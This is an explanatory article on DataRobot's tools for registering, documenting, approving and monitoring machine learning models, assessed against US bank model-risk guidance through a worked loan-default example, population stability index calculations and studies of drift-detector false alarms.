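# DataRobot's tools for documenting, approving and monitoring machine learning models

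## The company, its products and the bank guidance behind them

DataRobot is a Boston software company that sells a platform for building predictive models and running them in everyday business. It names customers in manufacturing, oil and gas, the public sector, life sciences, insurance and financial services. The platform also keeps a register of models, sends proposed changes to reviewers, drafts the documents that describe how a model works, and tracks how well the model performs in use. People in the industry use "machine learning operations", or MLOps, for the work of deploying, monitoring and updating models, and "governance" for the rules, records and approvals that surround it.

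US banks had a regulatory reason to want such tools. From April 2011 to April 2026, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, expected them to follow shared guidance on the risks of relying on models. Bankers call it SR 11-7, after the number of the Federal Reserve's covering letter.

Most public information about the software comes from DataRobot's own documentation and press releases, which are reliable enough about which functions the platform has but less reliable about how well those functions work in practice. Trade journalists and market analysts have covered the company's acquisitions and its market but have not tested its tools.

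### A model, from training to use

A predictive model takes known facts about a case and returns an estimate of something not yet known. Suppose a bank wants to estimate each personal loan applicant's chance of defaulting within a year, and has records of 40,000 past loans, of which 2,000 ended in default. Each record shows what the bank knew when the customer applied, such as income, existing debts and the purpose of the loan, and whether the customer defaulted. Modellers call the facts known beforehand features and the outcome the target. An algorithm searches the records for patterns that connect the features with the target, and those patterns make up the model. For a new application, the model returns a probability, say 0.07, which means that about seven in a hundred applicants of this kind can be expected to default. The bank then applies its own rule, declining anyone above 0.15 unless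 a loan officer overrides the decision.

The algorithm learns from records called the training data. A model's accuracy on these records means little, because a flexible algorithm can reproduce quirks of particular loans that will never recur, so the bank needs to test the model on loans the algorithm has not used. *Data partitioning and validation*, a page of DataRobot's documentation, describes the default method. The software sets aside 20% of the records as holdout data and divides the rest into five equal groups, or folds. For the bank, that makes 8,000 holdout loans and five folds of 6,400. The software trains a model on four folds and tests it on the fifth, repeats this until it has tested on each fold once, and averages the five scores.

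The bank then compares many models on those scores and picks the best. The top score among many models is usually partly luck, so it overstates how well the chosen model performs. The holdout loans are not used to train or choose the model, so testing it on them once afterwards gives a fairer estimate. DataRobot's older interface hides the holdout score behind a padlock until then. This estimate is still limited because, if the software spreads the defaults evenly, the bank's holdout data contain only 400 of them, all from the same years as the training data.

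The model is in production once the lending system starts sending it live applications. DataRobot uses the term "deployment" for the model in use together with its settings, monitoring records and history. The bank can later replace the model and keep the same deployment.

A model that passed its holdout test can still fail after launch. It keeps applying the patterns it learned in training while borrowers and the economy change. A shift in the incoming data is called data drift. For example, unemployment may rise, or the bank may start advertising to younger customers with short credit histories. If a redesigned application form records monthly instead of annual income, the model will still return a probability for every applicant, with no sign of an error. A manager may also use the model for small-business loans, which it wasn't trained to assess. The bank learns of the model's mistakes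 late, because it can take a year to find out whether the estimate for a loan was any good.

### From automated model building to MLOps

Jeremy Achin and Tom de Godoy founded DataRobot in 2012 after leaving data analytics jobs at the US insurer Travelers. According to the trade publication NS Insurance, they saw a shortage of data scientists and wanted software that would let people without rigorous training use predictive analytics. They built automated machine learning (AutoML) software, which tries many algorithms on a customer's data and ranks the results. According to DataRobot's *Glossary*, the main mode, Autopilot, first trains many models on 16% of the data, then trains the best 16 on 32% and the best eight of those on 64%. In the bank's case, these three rounds use 6,400, 12,800 and 25,600 loans. A leaderboard lists the models with their scores, and a diagram called a blueprint shows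 the steps each model follows to turn raw data into predictions.

Customers who could build models faster still had the problem of putting them to use. In June 2019 DataRobot (2019) cited unnamed industry analysts as saying that only a small percentage of AI models ever reached production, and that those few badly lacked governance and monitoring. The company gave no figure, and it made the claim while announcing a remedy, its purchase of the California start-up ParallelM. ParallelM's MCenter platform, launched in 2017, could run models on a customer's own servers or in the cloud, raise alerts in real time, and keep the audit records of actions on models that regulated industries need. ParallelM's chief executive, Sivan Metzger, said in TechTarget's *DataRobot acquisition of ParallelM to enhance AI management* that the two companies would combine parts of their software in a new MLOps product.

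DataRobot released DataRobot MLOps on 17 September 2019, the same day it announced $206 million of new funding. Until then, its monitoring had been part of its model-building product. DataRobot (2019) described the new product as one place to deploy, monitor and govern models built with any tool, and promised it would help customers comply with regulations and control access and changes to models in production. Support for models built with other tools matters to banks, which may use some models their own staff wrote in Python or R and others they bought.

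DataRobot went on to acquire the data preparation company Paxata (December 2019), AI technology from Boston Consulting Group (June 2020) and Zepl, a small cloud data science firm (May 2021), according to TechTarget's *DataRobot acquires Algorithmia to further MLOps goal*. It bought Algorithmia in July 2021, alongside a $300 million funding round that valued DataRobot at $6.3 billion. Algorithmia specialised in model serving, which means running models and returning predictions at high volume. DataRobot (2021) presented the acquisition as a complement to its existing monitoring and management tools, so the outline of the governance product appears to date from 2019. The company has since shifted its emphasis to AI agents, which use a language model to take actions through other software. Four of the six press releases from June to November 2026 in DataRobot's *Newsroom* have "agentic" in their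 titles.

### What SR 11-7 asked of banks

SR 11-7 consists of a short letter, the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), and a detailed attachment, the Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), numbered SR 26-2, replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. SR 11-7 was guidance, not law, and the agencies let banks scale how they applied it, so a community bank with a few moderately complex models could do much less than a large bank.

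The agencies defined a model broadly, as a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn input data into quantitative estimates. They also counted supplying the data and reporting the results as parts of the model. The bank's loan model therefore includes the feed from the application form and the screen where a loan officer reads 0.07, and a fault in either counts as a fault in the model.

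The agencies define model risk as "the potential for adverse consequences from decisions based on incorrect or misused model outputs". A model may be wrong, as when it treats monthly income as yearly income, or a sound model may be used for an unsuitable purpose, as when the small-business department uses the loan model. The risk grows with the model's complexity, with uncertainty about its inputs and assumptions, and with the breadth and impact of its use. The agencies also asked banks to consider their models together, because several that rely on the same data can fail at once. If the bank's loan model and its model for setting reserves both use one credit bureau's scores, an error at the bureau affects both.

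The agencies' guiding principle for managing this risk was effective challenge, which meant critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limitations and get it changed. It depends on incentives, competence and influence. A reviewer lacks the incentive if their bonus depends on launching the loan model on time, the competence if they cannot follow the statistics, and the influence if the head of lending can ignore their objections. The agencies suggested checking for influence by looking for cases where a validation had led the bank to change a model or its use.

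The rest of the guidance covers development and use, validation, and governance. Development begins with a clear statement of purpose. Developers should show that the data suit that purpose, test the model under a wide range of conditions, including extreme inputs, and compare it with alternative approaches. The agencies insisted that building a model is not a routine technical process, because so much depends on the developers' judgement. Automated model building is in tension with that view. Autopilot compares many models, but it ranks them by their scores on past loans, which doesn't show whether those loans resemble the ones the bank will make next year. The agencies also doubted that users would criticise models effectively, since people seldom challenge a result that favours them. For example, sales managers who earn commission on new loans are unlikely to complain about a model that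 approves too many.

**Validation** means checking that a model performs as expected for its purpose, and finding its limits. People who neither built nor use the model, and who have no stake in the verdict, should generally do the work; where developers do some of it, an independent party should review it critically. The agencies divided validation into three elements:

- Evaluation of conceptual soundness examines the model's design and the evidence behind it.
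- Ongoing monitoring checks that the model still works as customers, products and markets change. It includes benchmarking, a comparison with other models or data, and a study of the cases in which staff overrode the model. Frequent overrides, or overrides that consistently improve results, often point to a model that needs revision.
- Outcomes analysis compares predictions with what happened. One form of it, back-testing, uses a period that played no part in the model's development.

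The agencies stated that good performance on holdout data is no substitute for back-testing. DataRobot, however, uses "backtesting" to mean a form of cross-validation that tests models on chosen time periods. A bank that used those tests to choose its model could not also count them as the back-test in SR 11-7. Under SR 11-7, validation should start before a model is first used, and a model with significant deficiencies should be kept out of use or used only under very tight constraints. The bank should then review each model at least once a year.

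The agencies' guidance on **governance** covers the duties of the board and senior management, written policies, internal audit and the division of roles. An owner in the business is responsible for a model's use and performance, while control staff have the authority to restrict its use. The bank keeps an inventory of models in use, under development or recently retired, listing their purposes, restrictions, responsible staff and validation dates. It also documents each model in enough detail for someone unfamiliar with it to understand how it works and what it assumes.

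### Where DataRobot's tools fit

The glossary and two overview pages in DataRobot's documentation, *MLOps* and *Deployment*, describe tools that relate to all three parts of the guidance.

| Part of SR 11-7 | What the agencies asked of banks | DataRobot tools that bear on it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Development and use | State the purpose, test the model, compare alternatives, document the choices | Data partitions, Autopilot and its leaderboard, blueprints, compliance report |
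| Validation | Examine the design independently, monitor the model, compare predictions with outcomes | Compliance report as reading matter for validators, tracking of drift and accuracy, challenger models |
| Governance | Keep an inventory, assign responsibility, control changes | Registry, deployment inventory, approval workflow |

DataRobot mentioned regulation only in general terms in its 2019 press releases, but the link to SR 11-7 is clearer in its glossary. There, DataRobot says its compliance documentation can be used for regulatory validation and provides "comprehensive guidance" on what makes for effective model risk management. The agencies described SR 11-7 in almost the same words in 2011. DataRobot probably borrowed the phrase, since it suits a supervisor's guidance better than a report about a single model.

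Of DataRobot's features, challenger models match the guidance most closely. A challenger is an alternative model that runs on the same cases as the model in use, the champion, so that the bank can compare their results. The agencies wanted banks to make such comparisons for benchmarking and before replacing a model with a revised version. But DataRobot also offers automated retraining, which a customer can set up to replace the champion whenever a challenger outperforms it. The agencies wanted banks to validate any material change before it took effect, so a bank that followed SR 11-7 would have had to review the challenger before it replaced the champion.

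The data the customer supplies also limits what the tools can show. DataRobot can measure the loan model's accuracy only after the bank sends back the real outcomes, which DataRobot calls "actuals".

No tool in the table provides effective challenge. Software can put a document in front of a reviewer and record the decision, but the bank is responsible for the reviewer's pay, expertise and standing. The compliance report is also weaker as evidence because the software that built the model generates it, so it comes from the developer's side. The Federal Reserve and OCC warned banks not to rely on a model's developer as an objective or sole source on the model's quality.

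The agencies' guidance also covered products from outside vendors. A loan model built on DataRobot's platform is partly a vendor product, because the loans are the bank's but the algorithms and default settings come largely from DataRobot. Banks had to validate their own use of vendor products, require evidence from the vendor about the product's design, test results and limitations, and justify any customisation. The agencies also told them to keep as much knowledge as possible in-house and to plan for the vendor ending the contract or going out of business.

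## Documenting and approving a model before use

The bank's loan model has passed its holdout test, and the team that built it wants to connect it to the lending system. The team first enters the model in DataRobot's registry, completes a document for the bank's validators and asks for approval to deploy.

### What the registry records

The registry is a versioned inventory of models. According to DataRobot's *View and manage registered models*, customers group versions by the business problem they solve. The bank could keep an entry called "personal loan default", with the new model as its first version and next year's retrained model as its second. A version can be a model built in DataRobot, a custom model that the bank's staff coded themselves and run on the platform, or an external model that runs on other servers. The bank can also register challengers and automatically retrained models,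 according to DataRobot's *Model Registry*.

Each version links back to its sources, which engineers call its lineage. For a model built in Workbench, part of DataRobot's newer interface, the links lead to the experiment, the model and the training data, and show who created each one and when. If an examiner asks in two years which loans the model learned from, the bank can open the dataset. For an external model, the registry lists only the training and holdout data. After deployment, the software also draws the links as a graph, with solid lines for stored relationships and dashed lines for those it inferred from a model's settings. DataRobot's *Deployment overview* describes the dashed lines as less reliable because they can change when someone edits the code or settings.

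SR 11-7 also called for facts that no link supplies, such as a model's purpose, restrictions and validation dates. Staff can add these as key values, labelled entries such as "permitted use: personal loans only", but the software can't check that they are true. Staff also set each version's stage by hand (Registered, Development, Staging, Production or Archived), so the bank should compare the stage with the version's list of deployments. Retired models belong in Archived, because the agencies wanted recently retired models kept in the inventory and deleting a registered model permanently deletes all its versions.

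### The compliance report

A developer can generate the compliance report from the leaderboard or the registry and download it as an editable Word document. According to DataRobot's *Model Compliance*, the software automatically generates the black text, which describes the model's preprocessing, its performance, the impact of its features and details specific to the type of prediction. The blue italic text contains instructions for the bank on who should complete a section and what they need to provide.

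In the loan model's report, the software can describe how the model turns an application into a probability, give the model's scores and list the features with the most influence. One section covers sensitivity analysis, which tests how much the prediction changes when an input changes. The software has no record of why the bank wants the model, why it will decline applicants above 0.15 or when a loan officer may override that rule, so people have to write those parts. The report contains less about performance if the team generates it before unlocking the holdout data. If the team unlocks the data later, the software prompts them to generate the report again.

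Banks often have their own rules for the order and content of model documents, and an administrator can use the Template Builder to follow them. DataRobot's *Template Builder for compliance reports* describes two kinds of ready-made content: sections, which usually combine a chart or table with explanatory text, and components, which are the chart or table alone. The administrator drags these into order, adds sections of the bank's own text and inserts references to key values, such as the permitted use or the validation date. When a developer generates a report, the software replaces each reference with the value stored for that model. The administrator can preview the template with dummy data and then share it with other staff.

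The same freedom allows an administrator to delete a section from every report made with the template, including a section that tends to contain unfavorable findings about models. Developers can also edit the Word file after downloading it. A validator who suspects either change could generate a second report from DataRobot's default template and compare the two.

The report is available for only some models in the registry. On its marketing page *AI for Financial Services*, DataRobot promises that banks can document every model, including AI built outside DataRobot. But according to *Generate compliance documentation*, the report can be generated for DataRobot's own models and some custom models, but not for external ones. If a bank's model for setting reserves runs on the bank's own servers, someone will have to write the report without the generator.

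### From document to validation

The report is one step in a longer process, which DataRobot's *Compliance* sets out for each new model and each material change to an existing one:

1. The model's owner identifies a business need, and a developer builds the model.
2. The owner and developer write a detailed document on the model's development, implementation and use.
3. They give the document to the model risk management team, along with any code and data.
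4. The validation team replicates the process and runs statistical, analytical and qualitative tests.
5. The validation team reports its findings. The developers must fix reportable issues, while other findings are suggestions.
6. Once the validators approve, the governance team secures approval from stakeholders, tracks the fixes and monitors the model.

DataRobot says its report "satisfies Step 2" and so speeds up the steps that follow. The claim that it satisfies Step 2 is too strong, because the company's instructions leave the blue sections for people to complete. Seph Mard, DataRobot's head of model risk management, similarly wrote in the company's *Driving value into the model validation process using automated machine learning* that automation would cut documentation from weeks or months to seconds, but that can only be the time it takes to generate the file.

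The claim about later steps is more plausible. Mard cites a McKinsey survey in which 76% of respondents at leading financial institutions called incomplete or poor documentation the largest barrier to their validation timelines. Validators who receive every report laid out in the same order, with the scores already filled in, should spend less time asking for missing material, though they still have to do the validation.

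Validators who replicate a model by running the same data through the same software with the same settings should get much the same result. This confirms that the developers recorded their work properly, but the copy will repeat any mistake in the original design. The validators learn more by building a simpler model with different tools and finding out why the two disagree about particular applicants. A person has to choose that comparison and judge whether the disagreements matter, and few such judgements can come from a chart. The 2024 paper *Model Validation Practice in Banking* describes validation as a mixture of statistics, business, computer science and regulatory compliance.

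Testing requires the same kind of judgement. *Model Validation Practice in Banking* (2024) emphasises testing across a range of scenarios. For the loan model, a validator would want to include a recession, even if none of the 40,000 past loans dates from one. The validator must decide how severe the recession should be and what result would be unacceptable.

A blog post on validation, part of DataRobot's *Automating Model Risk Compliance*, follows a validator who is checking a model of loan defaults. The software ranks features by permutation importance, which measures how much worse the predictions become when one feature's values are shuffled among the records. The two most influential features are the loan's grade and the applicant's income. A chart also shows that predicted risk falls as income rises. DataRobot suggests that the validator may approve the model's construction because both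 features suit the problem.

A sceptical validator would ask where the loan grade came from. It is usually a lender's own estimate of credit risk, so the model may be repeating an earlier judgement. If staff assign the grade after the model has to run, the model can't use it at all. The validator would also ask about applicants missing from the data. The bank has repayment records only for people it lent to, so the model has learned nothing directly about those the bank turned down. It will now have to assess some of them, and charts of the 40,000 loans can't show how well it will do.

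DataRobot also interprets effective challenge loosely. In its workflow, suggestions that the developers need not act on "demonstrate an effective challenge". Optional suggestions show that someone read the document, but not that the reviewers had the influence SR 11-7 called for.

### One vendor for the model and the evidence

The report comes from the developer's side, which is an obvious objection to relying on it. The objection is stronger because DataRobot says the documentation provides evidence that the model is conceptually sound and appropriate for its purpose, when the validators should decide both.

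The objection is weak when applied only to the development document, because SR 11-7 made developers responsible for writing it. Automation may even make the document more accurate and complete. The software takes scores and settings directly from the model, whereas a developer working by hand might paste in figures from an earlier version or leave out an unflattering chart.

The objection is stronger when validators use the same software for their tests, because one mistake can then affect the model, its scores and the report together. Suppose many of the bank's customers took out several loans, and the team let the software divide the records at random. Some customers would then have loans in both the training and the holdout data. The model could do well partly because it had been trained on other loans to the same customers, and every performance chart would look better than it should.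 A validator would find the problem by checking the raw data for repeated customer numbers, but not by reading the charts alone.

DataRobot has also sold validation as a service. IoT ONE's *Independent Model Validation through DataRobot's AI Services* summarises a DataRobot case study about an unnamed US fintech firm that had built credit, fraud and dealer scoring models on the platform. The firm had begun working with a bank and needed independent validation, so it hired DataRobot's AI Services team. The team reviewed the documents and methods, tested the models and wrote the validation report, and the firm planned to bring the team back every year. DataRobot calls this validation independent because the team operates separately from the rest of the company. But DataRobot had an interest in the outcome, since finding fault with its software could have cost it sales, so the bank had good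 reason to want a second opinion.

DataRobot responds to concerns about the report by saying that it is "not prescriptive in format and content" and serves as a template. A bank can therefore add its own tests, correct the text and remove claims it doesn't accept. This addresses the complaint that the report is generic, but rewriting it produces no new evidence about the model. Validators can get that evidence outside the platform. DataRobot lets customers retrieve model data through its programming interface and, for many models, download scoring code, a portable copy of the model that runs on other systems. With these, a validator can recompute the scores independently and try applications that the developers never considered.

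### Approval policies

By default, the software requires no approval before deployment, according to DataRobot's *Governance*. To require approval, a bank has to create an approval policy, which sends changes of a chosen type to reviewers.

DataRobot's *Deployment approval policies* lists the changes that can trigger an approval policy, including creating or deleting a deployment, replacing its model, changing its status or importance level, and deleting its monitoring data. Requiring approval to delete monitoring data matters because someone could otherwise erase the record of a model's poor performance. The administrator can restrict a policy to certain groups of users, name the reviewers, and have the software remind them at intervals from 12 hours to seven days.

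A policy also depends on the deployment's importance, which may be Critical, High, Moderate or Low. The person who deploys the model chooses the level. DataRobot's *Deploy registered models* suggests weighing the number of predictions, the level of exposure and the potential financial impact, but gives no formula. If the bank's policy covers only levels above Low, a developer could avoid review by marking the loan model Low. The bank can prevent this by applying the policy to every level. It should also check which user groups the policy covers, because a policy that covers only the data science group won't stop someone in marketing from deploying a model.

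If the administrator names no reviewers, the bank's MLOps administrators become the reviewers. They usually monitor deployments and help with debugging, among other things, and may know little about credit risk, so the bank would do better to name its model risk team. According to DataRobot's *Model deployment approval workflow*, nobody can create and approve a deployment from the same account. This stops developers from approving their own work, but it doesn't stop a colleague whose bonus depends on the same launch from approving it.

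In DataRobot's older interface, a deployment flagged as needing approval can still make predictions while it waits, though DataRobot recommends contacting an administrator before using it. Predictions made after approval carry an "APPROVED" mark in the data returned with them, so the bank could program its lending system to reject any prediction without the mark. In the newer interface, a deployment covered by a policy starts as a draft and can't make predictions, accept actuals or run scheduled jobs. Approval activates it automatically.

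A draft deployment's overview page shows a setup checklist, which the administrator can tailor by writing a monitoring plan. The plan lists the settings the bank expects, with a hint for each, and the checklist marks each setting as not enabled, partially enabled or enabled. For the loan model, the plan might include an association ID, which is used to match each prediction with its later outcome, and a hint to use the loan application number. The ID is worth checking before launch because DataRobot's accuracy tracking leaves out predictions made before the ID is set. DataRobot tells owners to complete the checklist before they request approval.

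The administrator can decide in advance what happens if reviewers don't respond. DataRobot gives the example of cancelling a model replacement that nobody has reviewed within seven days. DataRobot's *Approval workflows*, a reference for programmers, shows that the automatic action can be either "cancel" or "approve". **A review that times out can therefore end in approval**, and the loan model could go live because the reviewer was on holiday. Deleting a policy also immediately applies its automatic action to any deployments still awaiting approval. A bank that wants to prevent approval without review should choose "cancel" or set no automatic action, and should limit who can edit or delete policies.

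Approval policies also apply only to deployments in DataRobot. The bank needs its own controls to keep an external model switched off until someone approves it. It also needs controls for downloaded scoring code, which a department could run without creating a deployment.

### How much time the tools save

The most detailed customer figures come from Financiera Efectiva, a Peruvian lender that had to adapt its models to a new regulation on model risk. According to DataRobot's *Financiera Efectiva increases credit access by 8% with AI*, the lender produced its documentation four to five months faster and generated 3,000 pages of reports, half of them automatically. It also deployed 18 models in one year, which it said would have taken four to five years on its previous platform. DataRobot does not explain how the figures were measured, and the comparison with the old platform appears to be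 the lender's own estimate. If the 3,000 pages cover those 18 models, people still had to produce about 83 pages per model.

DataRobot also advertises "50% Faster MRM" (model risk management), but names no customer and gives no method. Two other figures measure the time spent building models rather than documenting or validating them. *DataRobot reduces costs for financial firms*, by the analyst firm Nucleus Research, reports that businesses cut model development time by up to 50%. The case study *Valley Bank achieves 22% reduction in AML false positives with DataRobot* reports that the bank now creates or retrains models in a day instead of weeks.

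No independent study appears to have measured how much time the tools save on documentation or validation, or whether validators find more or fewer faults when they work from generated reports. Faster model building could even slow validation down if a lender doesn't add staff. A lender that goes from four models a year to 18 gives its validators more than four times as many to replicate and test.

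## Monitoring a model in use

The bank's reviewers have approved the loan model, and the lending system now sends it about 50 applications a day. The bank must wait a year to learn which new borrowers default. Until then, it can check only whether the applications and predictions still resemble those from the model's development. DataRobot measures changes in them as data drift, and also measures accuracy once the outcomes are known. Under SR 11-7, the drift figures would have counted towards ongoing monitoring and the accuracy figures towards outcomes analysis.

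### Feature drift and target drift

DataRobot's *Data drift* describes two kinds of drift. Feature drift is a change in the model's inputs, such as applicants' incomes, and target drift is a change in its predictions. The name "target drift" can mislead, because the loan model's target is whether a borrower defaults, and the software measures the change in predictions before anyone has had time to default.

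The baseline for feature drift is the training data, or a random sample of it if the dataset is larger than 500MB. The baseline for target drift is the model's predictions on the holdout data, which for the bank are 8,000 probabilities. Both baselines come from past loans to applicants the bank accepted, but the model now also scores people the bank will turn down. The bank may therefore see some drift in the first week, before anything has changed.

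The software compares two distributions by sorting the values into bins and calculating the share of records in each. A numeric feature has 13 bins. Ten cover the range of the training data, two hold values below or above that range, and one holds records with no value. For a categorical feature such as the loan's purpose, the 25 most common categories have a bin each and the rest share one. There are separate bins for missing values and for categories that never appeared in the training data, such as a purpose the bank has just added to its form. For text, the software takes the 1,000 most frequent words in the training data and compares the share of records that contain each word. A few new words make little difference, but the drift would be large if many applicants began writing in another language.

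### The population stability index

DataRobot's interface measures drift with the population stability index (PSI), which du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, call something of an industry standard in credit scoring. If q is a bin's share of the training data and p is its share of the production data, then

PSI = Σ (p − q) ln(p/q)

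where the sum runs over all the bins. A bin whose share stays the same adds nothing. If the share rises, both factors are positive, and if it falls, both are negative. The product is positive either way, so changes in different bins can't cancel out.

Suppose, for simplicity, that the bank divides income into four bins, each holding 25% of the training data. The table shows the applications from two later months.

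| Income bin | Training share | March share | Added to March PSI | April share | Added to April PSI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest | 25% | 40% | 0.071 | 40% | 0.071 |
| Second | 25% | 25% | 0.000 | 30% | 0.009 |
| Third | 25% | 20% | 0.011 | 20% | 0.011 |
| Highest | 25% | 15% | 0.051 | 10% | 0.137 |
| **PSI** | | | **0.13** | | **0.23** |

The lowest bin grew equally in both months. April's PSI is higher mainly because the highest bin shrank further, and the logarithm gives extra weight to a large proportional fall.

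DataRobot's default drift threshold is 0.15, which is unrelated to the bank's rule of declining applicants above 0.15. March's figure is below the threshold, so income counts as healthy, even though the share of applicants in the lowest bin has risen by more than half. April's figure is above it, so the model's status depends on how much it relies on income, which DataRobot measures by permutation importance. According to *Set up data drift monitoring*, a deployment is "Failing" by default when at least one high-importance feature exceeds the drift threshold, and "At Risk" when only low-importance features do. If income is a high-importance feature, the loan model is "Failing" in April, and DataRobot advises owners to investigate immediately. Otherwise it is "At Risk", and DataRobot advises them to monitor it closely.

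Under this rule, a single important feature at 0.16 turns the status red, while 25 features at 0.14 leave it green.

PSI is most useful for catching sudden faults in the data. If the redesigned application form started recording monthly instead of annual income, 97% of applicants might land in the lowest of the four bins, with 1% in each of the others. The PSI would then be about 3.3, more than 20 times the threshold, and the bank could find the fault within days, long before the first default.

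Watching the predictions alone is less reliable. Du Pisanie and colleagues point out that drift in one feature may raise predicted risk while drift in another lowers it, leaving the average prediction unchanged.

### Accuracy

DataRobot measures accuracy by using the association ID, here the loan application number, to match each prediction with its outcome. According to DataRobot's *Set up accuracy monitoring*, the bank uploads a file of these outcomes, called actuals. For the loan model, the file would list each application number with a 1 for a default or a 0 otherwise. DataRobot shows accuracy once at least 100 predictions have matching actuals.

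The default metric for a classification model is LogLoss, which penalises a model most for being confident and wrong. If the model gives an applicant a 0.07 chance of default and the applicant doesn't default, the penalty is −ln(0.93), or about 0.07. If the applicant does default, the penalty is −ln(0.07), or about 2.66. LogLoss is the average penalty, so lower is better. The bank can add other metrics, such as AUC, which is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher probability of default than a randomly chosen borrower who didn't default. DataRobot's *Accuracy* gives the model's score on the holdout data as the baseline. A green status means accuracy is similar to when the bank deployed the model, yellow means it has declined, and red means it has declined severely.

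Lenders have to wait to check a model's default predictions because default, according to du Pisanie and colleagues, usually means missing three payments in a 12-month cycle. In their example, a lender takes on 100 customers with an average default probability of 5%, and must wait the full 12 months to compare the number of defaults with the expected five. Even then, 100 outcomes are weak evidence about the model, because anything from one to nine defaults would be unsurprising if every probability were exactly right.

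The bank also has to be careful about when it uploads outcomes. If it reports defaults as they happen and all other loans at the end of the year, the early scores will cover only defaulters and look very poor. Reporting every loan as sound and correcting the record when a borrower defaults would also distort the scores, because DataRobot replaces the old outcome but doesn't recalculate scores that already used it. To correct them, the bank would have to clear the deployment's statistics and upload the outcomes again. It is safer to wait until all of a month's loans are 12 months old and upload their outcomes together.

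The loan model predicts default within a year, so a bank that wants an earlier signal could track missed payments in the first three months as a separate custom metric. A short window produces results sooner but misses later defaults. In a blog post on monitoring, DataRobot gives the example of a validator who prefers a six-month definition of default to the developer's three-month one.

The comparison with the baseline is also unreliable because the bank learns outcomes only for the applicants it accepts, and it now declines most of those the model scores above 0.15. Removing the riskiest applicants tends to lower the default rate and with it the LogLoss, so the model may look better than its baseline even if it has become worse at judging the remaining applicants. A validator could correct for much of this by recalculating the baseline on only the holdout loans that the model scores below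 0.15.

### Fairness, alerts and unusual applications

DataRobot's *Fairness* describes tests that show when the model fails to meet preset fairness conditions for a protected feature, such as gender. According to DataRobot's *Set up fairness monitoring*, the tests work only for models that choose between two outcomes, as the loan model does, and the bank must provide training data. But du Pisanie and colleagues note that credit models usually can't use race or gender, so a lender may not have the data the tests need.

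The software can send alerts about drift, accuracy and fairness within the platform, by email or to another system. DataRobot's *Configure notifications* states that these alerts are off by default, although monitoring continues without them. Unless an owner turns them on, the loan model could have the status "Failing" for weeks before anyone opens the dashboard.

Drift figures describe groups of applications, so a loan officer can't use them to see whether a particular applicant is unusual. For that, DataRobot offers "humility rules", which the bank can use to send an application to an analyst if, for example, it contains a value that was rare in the training data. The software counts how often each rule applies. A rising count may mean the model needs retraining on a wider range of applicants.

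### What a drift alarm means

DataRobot says in its documentation that a model loses predictive power as its input data drifts away from the training data. This is often true, but drift doesn't always reduce accuracy, and a model can also get worse without drift.

Suppose mortgage rates rise. Applicants earn the same but have less left over, and people on middle incomes start defaulting twice as often. Every income bin keeps its share, so the PSI for income stays at zero. The predictions don't drift either, because the same inputs produce the same probabilities. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) explains that software can detect a change in the inputs without the outcomes, but typically needs them to detect a change in how inputs and outcomes are related.

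Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026) deliberately produced such a failure in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*. They simulated data from a survey on mental health in the technology industry, where a model predicted who had sought treatment. Over 20 steps, they halved the influence of the most important input, how much a condition interfered with work, without changing the inputs themselves. The model's precision, the share of its positive predictions that were correct, fell from 0.78 to 0.69. But a drift measure related to PSI never rose above 0.013 for that input, and the alarm threshold was 0.1.

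At least one of the 22 inputs crossed that threshold in 14 of the 21 samples, but these alarms were due to chance. They began before precision had fallen much and were unrelated to how far the link had weakened. Checking precision directly worked better when outcomes were available immediately, and raised the alarm after about ten simulated days. A one-week delay in the outcomes postponed the alarm to about day 17, and the bank's outcomes take a year to arrive.

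Chance alarms are common in small samples because the bin shares vary even when the population doesn't. Karasan and Hekimoğlu (2026), in *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures for Credit Risk*, set out a result that earlier statisticians had proved. If there is no drift, PSI approximately follows

(1/n + 1/m) × χ² with B − 1 degrees of freedom

where n is the number of baseline records, m the number of production records and B the number of bins. A chi-square variable has an average equal to its degrees of freedom, so the expected PSI is (B − 1)(1/n + 1/m). In simulations without drift, Karasan and Hekimoğlu found that an alarm set by this formula to go off 5% of the time did so in 4% to 6% of cases once both samples had at least 400 records.

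With ten bins, a large baseline and one day's 50 applications, the expected PSI is about 9/50, or 0.18, which is above DataRobot's default threshold even though nothing has changed. With a month's 1,500 applications, it is only 0.006. The bank should therefore judge drift over a month and check the sample size that DataRobot shows below the drift chart. The same caution applies to segmented analysis, which DataRobot's *Monitoring* describes as a way to filter drift and accuracy by attributes such as region. If the bank has 30 branches, each receives an average of only 50 applications a month.

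Real data can be noisier than the formula suggests. In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) drew 30 daily batches from an unchanging set of census records with 14 features, and calculated PSI with ten bins and an alarm threshold of 0.2. PSI raised false alarms on all 30 days with 50 records a day, on 29 days with 100, on an average of 12.2 days with 150 and 1.6 with 200, and on none with 300 or more. With 100 records, the formula predicts alarms on only about seven days, even if an alarm on any of the 14 features counts. Sparse bins probably explain much of the difference, since PSI rises steeply when a bin is almost empty. Karasan and Hekimoğlu recommend at least 400 records in the smaller sample. Below that, they prefer the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which raises fewer false alarms but misses more real changes. DataRobot offers it through its programming interface but not on its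 dashboard.

Larger samples remove most of this noise, but the remaining drift may still be harmless. *CredWise* (2026) compared loans from 2018 with those from 2007 to 2016. The PSI was 0.33 for the share of available revolving credit that borrowers used, 0.15 for the interest rate and only 0.01 for annual income. Credit use would have crossed DataRobot's default threshold, and the interest rate would have narrowly crossed it. *CredWise* cautions that these figures alone do not establish that a model has got worse.

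In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) tested how well detectors' alarms predict a loss of accuracy. They used 14 datasets in which the data changed between training and use, and gave each detector batches of 128 records without outcomes. In seven datasets the models' accuracy fell by more than 4.8 percentage points, which the researchers classed as harmful. In the other seven it fell by less or rose. One standard test of whether two samples come from the same distribution raised an alarm on at least 68% of the batches in each harmful dataset, but also on every batch in five of the other seven. These five included a credit default dataset, where accuracy fell by 2.8 points, and an income dataset, where it rose by 9.4.

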